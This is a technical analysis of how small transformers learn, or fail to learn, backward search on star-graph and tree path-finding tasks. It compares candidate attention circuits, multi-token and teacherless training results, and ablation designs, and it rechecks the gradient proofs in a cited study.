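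All four mechanisms can use the same previous-token head, so a previous-token pattern in a layer-1 attention map does not show which mechanism is present. The reverse circuit needs a sharp pattern at position 10 of the example, so a blurred row there would be evidence against it. But a general-purpose previous-token head produces a sharp row at every position, regardless of how the second layer uses the head's output.

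A previous-token head need not be part of a working copying circuit. When Fittschen and colleagues trained a model on an artificial language of crossing brackets, it formed previous-token heads but no induction heads. In their English model, zeroing first-layer attention left a previous-token head with a perfect score, while the induction head's score fell from 0.70 to 0.22.

### What the reduced model rules out

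The reduced transformer of Huang and colleagues cannot contain the standard induction circuit under any training objective, because its layer-2 keys come only from the original tokens, which makes K-composition impossible. Comparisons within the reduced model therefore do not test the reverse circuit against ordinary induction.

The reduced model can still look forward in another way. Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm for induction that does arithmetic on position information. A version of it fits the reduced model when 6 is the last token of the example:

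1. Layer 1 matches the 6 at position 10 with the other copies of 6 and fetches their position labels, including the label for position 3.
2. Layer 2 uses its position matrix to turn the label for position 3 into attention to position 4.
3. The first output head reads what layer 1 fetched for position 4. With these weights, layer 1 matches tokens by content, so it fetched the 0 that stands there.

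The output is 0, the correct second prediction. The reduced architecture therefore does not force the reverse circuit to fail on this prompt, and the failure comes from the circuit's particular weights.

### The composition label in the tree study

Brinkmann and colleagues describe the deduction head inconsistently. In the main text, they give its pattern as [A][B] … [B] → [A], where A is a source and B is a target, so the head returns the source. In Appendix C, they call it a "reverse induction head" that uses K-composition, but give the pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B], which is the ordinary induction pattern and would lead the model down the tree instead of up.

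The same appendix contains a formula for how the second layer matches tokens:

$$M^{1}_{QK} = \bigl(\mathrm{MLP}^0(W^0_{OV}W_E) + W^0_{OV}W_E\bigr)\,W^1_{QK}\,W_E^\top.$$

Here $W_E$ contains the token embeddings, $W^0_{OV}$ determines what the first attention head writes, and $\mathrm{MLP}^0$ is the feed-forward network that follows it. The output of the first layer appears only to the left of $W^1_{QK}$, and the right side contains the original embeddings. Brinkmann and colleagues follow Elhage and colleagues in putting the query on the left and the key on the right, so the formula describes Q-composition.

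The algorithm in the main text also requires Q-composition. A position on the path does not contain the goal at first, and probes could read the goal there only after layer 1. The deduction head can therefore search for the goal only if its query uses the information that layer 1 moved to that position. The key needs no information from layer 1, because the target node is already at the position the head is looking for.

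The formula covers only where the head attends. The head copies the source node, which layer 1 had moved to the target's position, so the value also depends on layer 1. This suggests that the deduction head combines Q-composition and V-composition, like the reverse reasoning circuit. "Reverse induction head" fairly describes the direction in which it copies, but the K-composition label and the pattern in the appendix look like mistakes.

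The formula leaves out the terms in the second layer's scores that have the first layer's output on the key side. It therefore cannot show that those terms are small, or that K-composition is absent from the trained model.

### The ten-token prompt under each rule

The prompt is 3, 7, 6, 0, 7, 2, 3, 6, 0, 3, with goal 0, start 3 and correct path 3, 6, 0. The table below applies each rule to this prompt and to a version with the final 3 changed to 6. It assumes that attention is sharp and that anti-induction ignores the last position. It omits matches at position 1, which has no token to its left.

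| Last token | Mechanism | Searches for | Attends to positions | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Induction | 3 as the preceding token | 2 and 8 | 7 and 6 |
| 3 | Anti-induction | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | Reverse circuit | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | Induction | 6 as the preceding token | 4 and 9 | 0 and 0 |
| 6 | Anti-induction | 6 | 3 and 8 | 7 and 3 |
| 6 | Reverse circuit | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Unlike the reverse circuit, induction and anti-induction don't use the goal. When the last token is 3, the start node, induction finds both edges that leave it and predicts 7 and 6 with equal probability. Anti-induction returns 2 only because the edge 7→2 happens to come before 3→6 in the list.

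When 6 is the last token, induction gives the correct answer, 0. Induction can therefore provide the forward look-up that the reverse circuit lacks, and training with teacher forcing reinforces this even while the choice of arm is still a guess.

Induction on 6 gives a clean result partly because of the order of the edges. The edge 3→6 comes last, so the goal in the query follows its 6, and both matches lead to 0. If the edge list were 3→6, 7→2, 6→0, 3→7, induction would find 7 after one copy of 6 and 0 after the other. A reliable forward look-up has to favour the copy of 6 that is the source of an edge.

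### Inputs that separate the mechanisms

Induction depends on the last token and the reverse circuit depends on the goal, so changing each separately distinguishes the two mechanisms. In the table, a new last token changes only induction's output. If the goal changes from 0 to 2 instead, the reverse circuit's output switches from 6 to 7, while induction still predicts 7 or 6.

If a model's prediction depends on the goal, induction cannot be the complete explanation, but the model is not necessarily searching backward. A model that follows every arm forward and checks where it ends would also depend on the goal. To distinguish forward from backward search, an experimenter can replace the 6 at position 3 with 5, which turns the edge 6→0 into 5→0. The reverse circuit then predicts 5, even though no edge connects the start to 5. Induction still gives the start's two neighbours as candidates,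 and a forward search finds no arm that reaches the goal. This prompt lies outside the training distribution, so a trained model might behave unpredictably on it for other reasons.

Repeated random sequences also separate the mechanisms, if the experimenter measures attention at the right places. Suppose the sequence is a b c d a b c, and the model is at the second c:

- An induction head attends to d at position 4 and predicts d.
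- An anti-induction head attends to c at position 3 and predicts b.
- The reverse circuit fetches b from the position just before the last one, attends to b at position 2 and predicts a.

The usual induction score measures attention to d. Veitsman and colleagues also measure attention to the earlier c to identify anti-induction heads. Neither score would detect the reverse circuit, so low scores on both are not evidence that a model lacks it.

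Their retrieval task would also fail to detect the reverse circuit. A separator comes directly before the query character, so the circuit would fetch the separator and then search for it. A model could fail to retrieve the character on the left and still contain a working reverse circuit, or retrieve that character without one.

### Ablations that separate the mechanisms

Removing the previous-token head completely disables all of these mechanisms, so that test cannot distinguish them. The experimenter has to remove its output from one role in the second layer at a time:

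| Layer-1 output removed from | Induction | Anti-induction | Reverse circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Unaffected | Unaffected | Fails |
| Key | Fails | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Value | Unaffected | Fails | Fails |
| All three | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Veitsman and colleagues ran the key and value tests with path patching, which replaces the information flowing along one chosen route. In a first run, they stopped each token in the input string from passing its value to the next position and saved the resulting keys and values. In a second run, they inserted the saved keys to disable induction, or the saved values to disable anti-induction. Each intervention damaged copying in the corresponding direction. The procedure does not test the query, so it would not distinguish an anti-induction head from a reverse circuit.

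An experimenter can also cut the first layer's attention at particular positions. In the ten-token prompt, the reverse circuit depends on the links from position 10 to 9, which fetches the goal, and from position 4 to 3, which stores the answer. Induction on the final 3 instead depends on the links from position 2 to 1 and from position 8 to 7, which mark 7 and 6 as successors of the start.

Activation patching, which inserts an activation from another input, gives more specific predictions than deletion because it should change the answer to a particular token. Patching the goal 2 from another prompt into the query at position 10 should make the reverse circuit output 7. Replacing 6 with 5 in the value at position 4 should make it output 5. Neither change should affect induction. But removing 3 from the key at position 2 leaves induction with only position 8 to match, so it assigns high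 probability to 6 instead of splitting evenly between two tokens.

Accuracy alone can mislead, because the altered induction head produces the same answer as the reverse circuit without using the goal. An experiment has to establish which token the query carries and which token the value supplies, as well as whether the model finds the right node.

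## Training experiments and attention maps

A transformer can have enough layers for a backward search and still not learn one. When researchers train the same architecture on the same graphs with different objectives, test accuracy ranges from chance to 100%. High accuracy shows that a model has found some solution but not which one, so researchers also look at attention maps, which plot how strongly each position attends to the others.

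### The Clever Hans shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan used next-token prediction on star graphs to train a 12-layer transformer and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, from scratch, and to fine-tune GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer language model. Each model trained on 200,000 graphs of one shape and was tested on new graphs of the same shape. All three fitted their training data but did no better than random guessing on the new graphs, choosing the right arm 48% to 50% of the time when there were two arms and 19% to 20% of the time when there were five.

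Teacher forcing gives the model each correct node before it has to predict the next one. After the first intermediate node, an induction head is enough for the model to follow the only outgoing edge without locating the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

The researchers tested for the shortcut by giving trained models a random neighbour of the start node as the first step. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed the arm from that neighbour to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

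Once the model can predict the later nodes with the shortcut, they provide no training signal for the search. The model has to learn the whole search from the first intermediate node, and it gets credit only if every step is right. Suppose each step finds a given node in the edge list and outputs the token *k* places before it. With ten possible values of *k* and three steps, there are 1,000 combinations to try. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, without a formal proof, that learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps if the model has to find each step separately. They acknowledge that a model biased toward repeating one operation would have only ten options.

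They also changed what the models had to predict. The table gives test accuracy in percent for GPT-2 Large, counting the start node as part of each path:

| Training | 2 arms, 5 nodes | 2 arms, 20 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 10 arms, 5 nodes | 20 arms, 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| First intermediate node only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
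| Teacherless | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Path in reverse order | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

Training the model to predict only the first intermediate node makes the shortcut useless, but accuracy stays at chance. The shortcut therefore hurts training by removing the signal that the later targets would provide, so removing both the shortcut and those targets does not help.

Teacherless training keeps the later targets but removes the shortcut by replacing the correct answer tokens in the input with identical dummy tokens, so the model has to work out the whole path from the prompt. The model also receives dummy tokens at test time. This worked for GPT-2 Large on four of the six graph shapes that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested. The small transformer solved only the easiest shape and Mamba solved none, mostly because they could not fit even the training data.

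As GPT-2 Large learned the five-arm graph without a teacher, its accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal. A model that works backward would learn in this order, because it can find the node next to the goal in one step. A model that first chose an arm and then read along it would tend to get all the nodes right together. The learning curves are some evidence of backward search, but they do not show which components carry it out.

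### One target token for the whole search

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with six-layer transformers and eleven training runs per setting. No run solved the ordinary task or the version that asks for only the first intermediate node, but every run solved the reversed task.

Part of the difficulty is overfitting. With two arms, five-node paths and 100 possible node numbers, there are about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways to label a graph and choose its goal. A training set of two million examples almost never contains the same graph with two different goals, so a model can fit the answers through accidental combinations of nodes. Frydenlund therefore added copies of each graph with other goals. This was not enough for transformers with a causal mask. With these copies, however, encoder-only transformers, which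 have no causal mask, solved the two-arm task in every run when trained with random answer tokens hidden. With more layers, they also solved graphs with three to five arms in at least 91% of runs.

A transformer with the causal mask can represent a solution to the task. Frydenlund proved this by writing one in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The 2025 paper *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* likewise attributes the failure to optimisation under next-token prediction.

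In the 2025 study, Frydenlund calls the problem supervision adulteration. The extra information in the input lets most of the targets teach an easier task, which leaves one token to teach the search. Ordinary training still failed when the models saw new graphs throughout training and each graph had only nine nodes. Several changes made the task learnable for eight-layer transformers with a causal mask:

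- hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer tokens during training
- training the model to rank all the remaining path nodes in order, instead of predicting only the next one
- training on trees with extra branches and testing on stars
- naming a random node on the path in the query, instead of always naming the goal
- mixing graphs with different arm lengths

Random query nodes and mixed lengths leave the shortcut fully available, so a model can learn the search without losing it. Frydenlund argues that all these changes break the search into smaller problems. For example, if the query names the second node after the start, one backward step gives the answer, and a model that has learned this step can build on it. None of the changes worked reliably as the arms became longer or more numerous.

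In another experiment, Frydenlund had models write the first and last node of every arm, as pairs, before giving the path. The models learned which nodes were first and which were last, and could sort them. But they could not pair them correctly, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Connecting the two ends of an arm seems harder than choosing between arms.

Next-token prediction can teach a transformer a short backward search, but it has failed on slightly longer ones. Xu and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to predict only the first intermediate node. It predicted that node perfectly on four-node paths with two to five arms, which require two backward steps. On five-node paths, which require three, it stayed at chance, and increasing the number of layers to 16 or 32 did not help. The failures that Bachmann and Nagarajan report, and those that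 Frydenlund reports, are all on paths of at least five nodes.

### Multi-token prediction on stars and trees

Huang and colleagues kept teacher forcing and changed only how many tokens the model predicts from each position. Their main star graphs have two arms and five-node paths. They trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and averaged results over three runs. With a 16-million-parameter model, next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy for every training set size, while two-token prediction reached 100% with 0.5 million examples. They found a similar gap when they fixed the data at 0.5 million examples and varied the model size.

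Two-token prediction does not make the goal a target at the position that predicts the hard token. If the path is *s, a, b, c, g*, the targets at *s* are *a* and *b*, while the goal, *g*, is four tokens away. Frydenlund's argument suggests why the extra target could help anyway. The second output head receives a series of shorter problems:

| Last node in the input | Target of the second output head | Backward steps from the goal |
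|---|---|---|
| *s* | *b* | 2 |
| *a* | *c* | 1 |
| *b* | *g* | 0 |

The hard token, *a*, takes three backward steps, so a model that has learned the shorter searches needs to add only one. These targets encourage backward search but do not require it, since a model could get from *a* to *c* by following two edges forward. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used a prediction range that covered the goal. Huang and colleagues show that the range can be shorter.

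Their binary-tree experiment tests whether multi-token prediction helps only by removing the shortcut. These trees branch at every intermediate node, so a model can no longer find the next node just by following an edge from the previous one. On these trees, next-token prediction did improve with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model. Huang and colleagues conclude that multi-token prediction does more than prevent the shortcut.

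The comparison supports that conclusion, but the trees do more than remove the shortcut. Near the end of a path, the model must choose the child that leads to the goal, and one backward step is enough to find it. Next-token prediction on a tree therefore includes short versions of the search, which a star graph lacks. This could explain some of the improvement in next-token prediction. Huang and colleagues also warn that a large model with enough data might memorise every possible tree, and they consider the results with limited data or model size more informative.

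They then tried two tasks without an edge list. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target number. In 3-SAT, it assigns true or false to variables so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Test accuracy in percent was:

| Tokens predicted at once | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (NTP) | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
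| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The gain on 3-SAT is very large, though accuracy does not rise at every step. The gain on Countdown is less than five percentage points, and predicting two tokens makes almost no difference. The Countdown model was also larger and had more data, with 85 million parameters and a million examples, compared with 5.3 million parameters and 50,000 examples for the 3-SAT model. The Countdown figures are the best accuracy reached during training, while the 3-SAT figures come from the end of training.

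Multi-token prediction can therefore help on problems where the first token depends on the whole solution. Huang and colleagues analyse attention only on star graphs, so neither task provides evidence for the reverse reasoning circuit. Multi-token prediction does not always help. In a comparison on stories, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* found that multi-token targets made a model worse at predicting the next token.

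### Why accuracy does not identify the mechanism

On a graph with two arms, a model can succeed by searching forward. It follows one arm to its end and chooses the other if the goal is not there. Xu and colleagues looked for signs of this search in the model's attention. They added up the last position's attention to tokens in the edge list over all layers, and defined the backtracking ratio as the share that falls on the correct path. Equal attention to every edge gives a ratio of one divided by the number of arms.

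When the model solved graphs with three or more arms, the ratio was well above that baseline. With two arms, the ratio was close to one half, both for the four-node paths the model solved and for the five-node paths it did not. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model solved the two-arm graphs by elimination. Huang and colleagues' main star experiment also has two arms, so their model could have reached 100% accuracy in the same way.

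A model can also solve small graphs without searching. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that it could memorise where the answer appears for each order of the edges, then read off the node there. This would work even when the test graphs have new node numbers. A star with two arms and five-node paths has eight edges and 40,320 possible orders, so 500,000 examples would include each order about twelve times. With five arms, the graph has twenty edges and about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders, which is too many to memorise. Nothing suggests that the two-arm models of Huang and colleagues work this way, but their accuracy alone doesn't rule it out.

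### Learned weights in the two-layer models

Huang and colleagues also trained two-layer disentangled transformers on stars with two arms and three-node paths, using a million generated examples. Node labels come from ten possible numbers and the edges can appear in 24 orders, so there are only 725,760 different prompts. If the examples were a uniform random sample, they would include about three quarters of these prompts, so most test prompts could also appear in training. The reduced model has only 400 attention weights, far too few to store all the answers, and researchers can read the weights directly.

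The attention maps of the model trained with two-token prediction match the circuit on the ten-token example. The last position attends sharply to the goal in the query in layer 1, then to the goal's place in the edge list in layer 2. The model trained with next-token prediction develops neither pattern. Under both objectives, the first output head reads the node information from layer 2, while the extra output head in the two-token model reads it from layer 1.

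Huang and colleagues describe the layer-1 map as showing sharp attention to the preceding token at the last position and at position 4, where the goal appears in the edge list, but diffuse attention elsewhere. This does not fit a general solution, because a circuit that works for every prompt needs attention to the preceding token to be sharp at every target node in the list.

If the query named 2 as the goal instead of 0, the circuit would need position 6 to attend sharply to position 5. But layer-1 attention at position 6 would stay the same, because the causal mask hides the query from that position. If attention at position 6 is diffuse, the model either fails on the new prompt or solves it another way. An experimenter could check this by running the same edge list with both goals.

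The failure of next-token prediction on this graph is also surprising. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected three-node paths to be easy because the answer is the node before the goal, so the reduced architecture may be partly responsible. Huang and colleagues explain the difference through the gradients of the two objectives, but their proofs assume the same reduced architecture.

### Attention in the eight-layer model

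To test the idea in a standard transformer, Huang and colleagues trained a model with eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and 25 million parameters. The graphs have five arms and five-node paths, and the training set has a million examples. They recorded attention while the models generated the hard token:

| | Next-token prediction | Three-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 97% | 100% |
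| Test accuracy | 20% | 100% |
| Node that receives most attention | Start | Goal |
| Layers where this is clearest | 7 and 8 | 3 and 4 |

Chance accuracy with five arms is 20%, so the next-token model had largely memorised its training graphs. Huang and colleagues conclude that three-token prediction "successfully induces a *reverse reasoning* mechanism". The attention maps are consistent with that conclusion, but also with several other explanations.

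The two models differ both in how they were trained and in whether they solve the task. A model that guesses among the start node's neighbours does not need the goal, but any model that finds the right arm must use it, whether it searches forward or backward. Attention to the goal therefore helps distinguish a model that solves the task from one that guesses, but it does not show which direction the model searches.

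One of Frydenlund's RASP programs shows how a different algorithm could produce the same attention. It passes the identity of each arm's last node back along the edges to the arm's first node, on all arms at once. The model then picks the first node whose stored last node matches the goal. The position that predicts the answer looks up the goal, but most of the computation happens at positions inside the edge list, so attention from the answer position alone would not show it.

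In the five-arm example with the path 49, 63, 31, 73, 18, attention to 18 could be the first step of a backward search, and layers 5 to 8 are enough for the remaining steps. But Huang and colleagues report only the attention to the goal, and to show a backward search, the maps would also have to show the model using 73 and then 31.

The averaging in these maps could hide these later steps. Each map averages over eight attention heads and 544 test graphs. If one head attends only to the goal and the other seven ignore it, the average weight is 0.125, the same as if all eight gave it a weight of 0.125. Averaging over graphs has a larger effect if it is done position by position. The goal is always at the same place in the query, but shuffling moves its edge among twenty places in the list. A head that put all its attention on this edge in every graph would average only about 0.05 at each place,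 or 0.006 after averaging with seven heads that attended elsewhere. Such a map would show the model reading the goal from the query much more clearly than any of the look-ups that follow.

The prompt format also prevents a direct match with the two-layer circuit, because an equals sign separates the goal from the repeated start node, so the one-place shift can't reach the goal. The training signal differs too, since the extra output head in the two-layer model has the goal itself as its target. In the eight-layer model, the three targets at the repeated start node are 63, 31 and 73, which are three, two and one backward steps from the goal. These targets could well teach a backward search, but the model would learn it differently than in the two-layer analysis.

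A next-token model that solves the task would be a more informative comparison. Xu and colleagues' model solves it on four-node paths, and with three or more arms its attention also concentrates on the path between the goal and the start. Backward-looking attention is therefore not unique to multi-token prediction.

Xu and colleagues also say that this attention follows a backward order "from deeper to shallower layers". Taken literally, this is the reverse of the order a search from the goal would follow, because a transformer computes its shallow layers first. Their backtracking ratio adds the layers together, so it cannot show which order the attention follows.

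### What attention patterns can establish

A head that attends to the goal may be selecting a position or a node. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by rearranging the input tokens in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*. A positional head keeps attending to the same positions, while a symbolic head attends to the same tokens wherever they move. The reverse reasoning circuit needs both kinds, since layer 1 finds the goal by its position in the query and layer 2 finds the goal's edge by matching the node. The same test on the eight-layer model could show whether the attention in layers 3 and 4 is part of a fetching step or a matching step.

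Urrutia and colleagues also found that a head can attend to the right position without copying the information it needs. They trained a 12-layer transformer on a task in which each number says how many places to jump back, until the jumps reach a letter. In one example, the last position attended most strongly to the correct earlier position in layers 1, 2 and 3. It copied nothing in layers 1 and 2, because the letter had not yet reached that earlier position. The head copied the answer only in layer 3, so the attention map alone could not show when the copying happened.

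Conversely, a model's internal state can change while its attention hardly does. *STAR* (2026) describes a method for steering a robot-control model by altering its hidden states, the vectors that pass between layers. The attention maps looked similar with and without the change, and the share of attention on the object the robot was handling stayed about the same. This model is very different from a path-finding transformer, but both use values as well as attention weights, and an attention map shows only the weights.

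*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as a source of plausible hypotheses and argues that researchers have to intervene in a model to learn which components drive its output. *From Black Box to Bijection* (2025) intervenes in a small transformer trained on a combinatorics problem. The attention maps suggested that the model ignored one type of input and followed the heights along a path. The researchers then removed all attention to those inputs and examined the model's hidden states to confirm that it computed the heights.

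Interventions can also test whether a model fails at a task because it does not learn a particular attention pattern. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a task on which a transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers raised the attention scores at the positions that the solution requires, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. An equivalent experiment on star graphs would train a model with next-token prediction while raising its attention to the goal. If the model then learned to choose the right arm, that would support Huang and colleagues' claim that next-token prediction fails because it does not teach the model to attend to the goal. If the model still failed, the more likely obstacle would be connecting the goal to the start, as Frydenlund's experiments suggest.

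## Proofs about which training objective finds the circuit

The two-layer circuit can find the hard token, but that does not explain why training would produce it. Huang and colleagues address this with two theorems about training from zero weights. According to Theorem 2, multi-token prediction first trains layer 1 to attend one position back, then trains layer 2 to match the goal. According to Theorem 3, next-token prediction pushes layer 1's attention away from the preceding position. Both proofs simplify where nodes appear in the edge list. The main steps of Theorem 2 still hold with the correct positions. Theorem 3 fails because of how its proof averages over prompts, which is a separate problem from the simplified positions.

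### Gradient decoupling

In the reduced model, the second output head computes $f_2(Z) = S^{[1]}_{T,:}Z$, which contains no layer-2 weights. Training on its loss, $\mathcal{L}_2$, therefore changes only layer 1. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling. If $p$ is the probability that this output head gives the goal, their Lemma 4 says that small changes in the weights change the loss by

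$$d\mathcal{L}_2 = -\frac{1}{p}\bigl(z_T^\top\, dW_0^{(1)} Z^\top + dW_1^{(1)}[T,:]\bigr)\, J\bigl(S^{[1]}_{T,:}\bigr)\, Z e_{\text{goal}}.$$

The bracketed term is the change in layer 1's scores at the last position. The softmax matrix $J$ turns it into a change in attention, and $Z e_{\text{goal}}$ marks the positions that hold the goal.

The gradient of the hard token's loss, $\mathcal{L}_{1a}$, reaches layer 1 by two routes, through the query that layer 1 supplies to layer 2 and through the values that layer 2 copies. When layer 2's weights are zero, changing the query does not change where layer 2 attends, so the query route carries no gradient. The value route still carries gradient, but layer 2 attends equally to all ten positions, so it mixes their signals.

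Decoupling depends on fixing the second output head to read layer 1's block. In the design of Gloeckle and colleagues, the extra output heads sit on top of the whole trunk, so the gradients of their losses also pass through the later layers. The residual stream gives every output head a direct path to layer 1 under either objective. More generally, the goal is always one position before the last, so layer 1 can fetch it by itself, while the intermediate node has no fixed position.

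### Phase one: attending one place back

In the first phase of Theorem 2, the model trains only on $\mathcal{L}_2$. Huang and colleagues fix layer 1's content weights at zero and let its position scores depend only on distance, so one number, $w(k)$, is the score for attending $k$ places back from any position. They analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

At zero weights, position 10 gives each position a weight of 0.1. The goal stands at position 9 and once in the edge list, so its probability is 0.2. If $s_k$ is the attention weight $k$ places back, and $u_k$ is 1 when the goal is there and 0 otherwise, then gradient flow changes $w(k)$ at the rate

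$$\dot w(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{s_k u_k}{p} - s_k\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. One place back, $u_1$ is always 1, so the rate is 0.1/0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4. For the other eight distances, Huang and colleagues assume that the goal is equally likely to be at any place in the edge list. The rate is then 0.5/8 − 0.1 = −0.0375, and the gap between $w(1)$ and the other weights initially grows at 0.4375, or 7/16.

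But the goal is a leaf, so it appears in the edge list only as a target node, at position 2, 4, 6 or 8. These positions are at even distances from position 10, and the goal is at each of them in a quarter of prompts. The rate is therefore 0.5/4 − 0.1 = 0.025 for even distances and −0.1 for odd distances from 3 to 9. The single gap of 7/16 becomes 3/8 for even distances and 1/2 for odd ones, so $w(1)$ still grows faster than the weights at either.

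It also stays ahead. Suppose position 9 receives $x$ times as much attention as each place in the edge list. Huang and colleagues show that the gap then grows faster than

$$\frac{63}{8}\cdot\frac{x}{(x+1)(x+8)}.$$

This is positive for every $x$ but shrinks as the attention sharpens, so the gap grows without limit, roughly like the logarithm of training time. If the goal appears only at even positions, the exact rate changes, but both gaps still grow without limit.

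### Why the edge list learns the same pointer

Lemma 5 gives the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_2$ with respect to each entry of layer 1's position matrix. This gradient is nonzero only in the row for position 10. Positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 also need the pointer, and they learn it in Theorem 2 only because all positions share $w(1)$.

Huang and colleagues say that training alone preserves this sharing when the node labels are random. But their reduced model has a separate score for every pair of positions, so a gradient confined to one row would break the sharing at the first step. The architecture therefore has to impose it. Rotary position embeddings, a common way to encode position in language models, do this by making attention scores depend on distance.

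Without sharing, phase one would leave the edge-list rows uniform. Position 4 in the ten-token prompt would store an average of the first four tokens instead of 6, and freezing layer 1 after phase one would prevent the circuit from forming. If layer 1 kept learning, a case Theorem 2 does not cover, the hard token's loss could supply the missing rows. The goal's place in the edge list stores the intermediate node with an average weight of 0.34, compared with 0.25 across all eight places. Once position 10 attends to the goal in the query, training would therefore push layer 2 to attend to the goal's place in the edge list, and the value route can then sharpen that row.

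The trained model may be closer to this case. Theorem 2 predicts that every position after the first attends sharply to the position before it, but the attention map Huang and colleagues describe is sharp only at positions 4 and 10.

### Phase two: matching the goal

In the second phase, Huang and colleagues freeze layer 1 with perfectly sharp attention and train layer 2 on $\mathcal{L}_{1a}$. The query at position 10 now comes from the goal, and each position stores the token before it. The gradient strengthens the match between each node and itself, while the penalty on position 9 has to suppress the copy of the goal in the query.

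The proof assumes that only the goal's position in the edge list stores the right answer. But in a quarter of prompts, including the ten-token example, the edge from the start to the intermediate node comes last, and position 9 then stores the right answer too.

This delays the penalty on position 9. At zero weights, the average gradient raises its position weight at a rate of about 0.01. Once content matching has split the attention evenly between the two copies of the goal, the rate is −0.5 in three quarters of prompts and zero in the rest, for an average of −0.375. The penalty then grows without limit, as stated in Theorem 2.

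The theorem's description of the other weights needs correcting. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the gradient never changes the sum of the ten content weights that a given goal uses. These weights start at zero, so if the self-match weight grows without limit, the sum of the other nine must fall without limit. Huang and colleagues say that those nine settle at finite negative values. They also say that every position weight except the penalty stays at zero, which is impossible for the same reason. Layer 2 still selects the goal's edge after both corrections, because attention depends only on differences between scores.

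### Theorem 3: the gradient under next-token prediction

Theorem 3 keeps the same starting point but removes the second output head. Layer 2 has zero weights, so the first output head averages what all ten positions fetched. Let $u_j$ now be 1 if position *j* holds the intermediate node. The probability of the correct answer is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=1}^{10} S^{[1]}_{r,:}\,u.$$

At the start, position *r* attends equally to the *r* positions it can see. Raising $w(k)$ moves some of its attention to position *r* − *k*, which changes its term in the sum at the rate

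$$\frac{1}{r}\Bigl(u_{r-k} - \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} u_j\Bigr).$$

The term rises if the position *k* places back is more likely than average to hold the intermediate node. Huang and colleagues treat the node as occurring once, with a chance of 1/8 at each of the eight places in the edge list:

- **Positions 1 to 8:** every visible place has the same chance, so the average effect is zero.
- **Position 9:** it also sees itself, which holds the goal. Moving attention back into the edge list therefore helps slightly, and the term rises at 1/9 × (1/8 − 1/9) = 1/648.
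- **Position 10, one place back:** position 9 never holds the intermediate node, so the term changes at 1/10 × (0 − 1/10) = −1/100.
- **Position 10, further back:** the edge list may hold the node, so the term rises at 1/10 × (1/8 − 1/10) = 1/400.

Dividing by ten gives the effect on μ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial w(1)}\right] = \frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{1}{648}-\frac{1}{100}\right) \approx -0.00085, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial w(k)}\right] = \frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{1}{648}+\frac{1}{400}\right) \approx 0.00040.$$

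The second value applies to distances 2 to 8. At distance 9, only position 10 contributes, so the value is 0.00025. Huang and colleagues conclude that gradient descent lowers $w(1)$ and raises the weights for greater distances, so next-token prediction "actively repels the predecessor pointer".

### Redoing the calculation

The intermediate node occurs once among the four source positions and once among the four target positions. Its chance of being at any given position is therefore 1/4 instead of 1/8, which doubles every term above without changing any sign. The average probability also doubles, from 0.121 to 0.242, so dividing by it to get the gradient of the loss cancels the factor of two.

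Training minimises the average of −log μ over prompts. The proof's error is to divide the average change in μ by a single value of μ, as if μ were the same for every prompt. But μ varies even at zero weights, because more positions can attend to a token that comes early. If the intermediate node is at positions 1 and 4, its probability is 0.40, but at positions 6 and 7 it is only 0.11. The gradient of the logarithm contains a factor of 1/μ, so the second prompt counts about 3.6 times as much per unit of change in μ. Attending to nearby tokens helps in prompts like the second.

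The two edges that contain the intermediate node can occupy 12 equally likely pairs of places. Averaging the gradient over them gives the initial rates below, where a positive number means that training raises the weight:

| Places back | Method of the proof, with correct counts | $\mathcal{L}_{1a}$ averaged over prompts | Average of $\mathcal{L}_{1a}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{1b}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.018 | +0.016 | +0.090 |
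| 1 | −0.007 | +0.008 | +0.058 |
| 2 | +0.003 | +0.009 | +0.008 |
| 3 | +0.003 | +0.002 | −0.020 |
| 4 to 9 | +0.002 to +0.003 | −0.003 to −0.009 | −0.012 to −0.031 |

Accounting for the double occurrence therefore does not change the sign for $w(1)$, but averaging correctly does. Next-token prediction initially raises $w(1)$ and lowers the weights for distances of four or more.

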